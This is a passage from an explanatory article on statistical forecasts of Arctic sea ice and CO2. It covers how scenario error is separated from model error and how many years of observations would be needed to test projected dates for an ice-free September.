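| CMIP6 models | 821 | 21 |
| Regression on cumulative emissions | About 700 | 17 |
| Simple model adjusted to observations | 380 | 10 |

Measured this way, the regression is much closer to the unadjusted physical models than its early dates suggest. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in projected emissions growth rather than in how the ice responds.

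### Would a much longer record help?

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe a model by Castle and Hendry that uses 800,000 years of data in steps of 1,000 years. It has one equation each for atmospheric CO2, Antarctic temperature and ice volume, and changes in the Earth's orbit drive all three. Those changes are predictable far ahead, so the model can forecast the next 100,000 years.

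This record contains 16 waves of 100,000 years or longer by Müller and Watson's counting rule, and a recent ice age cycle lasts about 100,000 years. The Arctic record has only one wave as long as the forecast made from it. When the model generates its own CO2 path, its forecasts stay within the range of past ice ages.

The forecasts are very different when Castle and Hendry switch off the model's equation for CO2 and instead fix CO2 at 400 or 560 ppm as an outside input. Antarctic temperatures then stay above zero for thousands of years, and the implied global warming is more than 5°C.

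But even this record contains no CO2 concentration as high as 400 ppm, so the forecasts rely on the equations, including the physical rule that warming is proportional to the logarithm of CO2. People are now raising CO2 directly, but during the ice ages it both affected the climate and responded to it, so the data behind the forecasts reflect both influences. Patra (2026), in *Stochastic coupling of climate variables and ice volume over the Late Pleistocene*, models delayed effects of ice volume on both temperature and CO2. Steps of 1,000 years are also too long to show how much the planet warms by 2050.

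### How can a forecast be tested if its scenario was wrong?

The solution is to rerun the model with the path that the driver actually took, keeping the original coefficients and starting values. The total error then splits into two parts:

outcome − original forecast = (outcome − rerun) + (rerun − original forecast)

The last term is scenario error, which comes only from assuming the wrong path. The other term combines model error and unpredictable shocks.

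In the two-variable example, suppose a forecaster assumed x would fall to 8 and forecast a y of 4.32 for period 3, but x stayed at 10 and y was 5.4. Rerunning the forecast with x at 10 gives a y of 5, so 0.68 of the 1.08 error is scenario error and 0.4 remains. Future shocks alone give y a standard deviation of about 1.4 at that horizon, so an error of 0.4 is no evidence against the model.

Scenario error can move the 2023 ice regression's date for a nearly ice-free September by about seven years, without any change in how ice responds to CO2. For ice area alone, the regression's threshold is 464 ppm, which SSP3-7.0 reaches in 2033. Reaching it by then from the 417 ppm of 2021 would take CO2 growth of 3.9 ppm a year. NOAA's global average was 425.6 ppm in 2025, and at 2.5 ppm a year it would reach 464 ppm around 2040.

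The version that combines area with volume projects ice loss too early, and a more realistic CO2 path can't correct this. Under SSP3-7.0, it gave a median date of 2024 for a nearly ice-free September and a 95% chance of one by 2027. Its threshold is 430 ppm, so at the CO2 level of 2025 it implies an ice area of only about 1.3 million square kilometres. Measured September extent was still above 4 million, and the difference between area and extent is too small to explain the gap. This version also fitted the historical data worst.

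Rerunning a VAR's forecast with the path that actually occurred can make the model look more accurate than it is if that path contains information about the outcome, as CO2 growth does in El Niño years. Treating CO2 as an outside input in the rerun prevents this problem within the same year.

When Bennedsen and colleagues ran their model from 1959 to 2022 with actual emissions and actual forcing from other sources, its simulations were similar to the observations. But they had estimated the coefficients on the same years, so this shows that the model is consistent with the past but doesn't test its ability to forecast. The 30-year test by Castle and colleagues is stronger evidence of forecasting ability. Their model also forecast greenhouse gas forcing, with a typical error of only 0.02 watts per square metre, so scenario error had little influence on the results.

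### What can the ice since 2018 show?

The Arctic VAR has passed two short-range tests. It forecast an average sea ice extent of 4.25 million square kilometres for September 2021. For September 2022, Sea Ice Outlook's *2022 July Report* (2022) gives a forecast of 4.68 million and a 90% band from 4.10 to 5.28 million. According to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, extent averaged about 4.9 million in both months, above both forecasts but inside their bands.

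These forecasts covered only a few months, so they mostly test the model's short-run behaviour. Between the two years, the forecast rose by 0.43 million square kilometres, equal in size to about four years of the model's average projected decline up to 2060. A date calculated from a single starting point can therefore easily move by a few years.

September ice has declined much more slowly since 2007 than before. Its extent was about 4.3 million square kilometres in 2007 and about 4.4 million in 2024, with a record low of about 3.6 million in 2012. Starting the comparison in 2007 exaggerates the slowdown, because extent was unusually low that year. The quadratic trend reaches 1 million square kilometres in 2039. To fall that far by then, extent would have to shrink by about 0.23 million square kilometres a year from 2024, twice the VAR's average rate.

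The pause doesn't rule out an ice-free September around 2060, because a slow natural fluctuation could hide the effect of rising CO2 for many years. Such fluctuations can also speed up ice loss, and may have caused part of the rapid loss before 2007.

A rough calculation shows how long a proper test would take. From 4.25 million square kilometres in 2021, a straight line that reaches zero in 2054 falls by 0.13 million a year, and one that reaches zero in 2075 falls by 0.08 million. If individual Septembers scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.44 million, the estimated rate has the following standard error:

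| Septembers observed | Standard error of the yearly decline (million km²) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.009 |

Eight Septembers, such as 2019 to 2026, are too few to distinguish a decline of 0.05 million a year from one of 0.13 million. Separating the 2054 and 2075 lines takes about 16 years, and longer if slow fluctuations make neighbouring years similar or if the two CO2 paths take time to diverge.

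Annual averages would test the Arctic VAR more quickly, since it forecasts the same decline in every month. In the model of Castle and colleagues, the typical one-year error for annual ice extent is only about 0.18 million square kilometres. With that much scatter, a trend fitted to eight years of data would have a standard error of 0.028 million square kilometres a year, small enough to distinguish the VAR's expected decline of 0.11 million a year from no decline.
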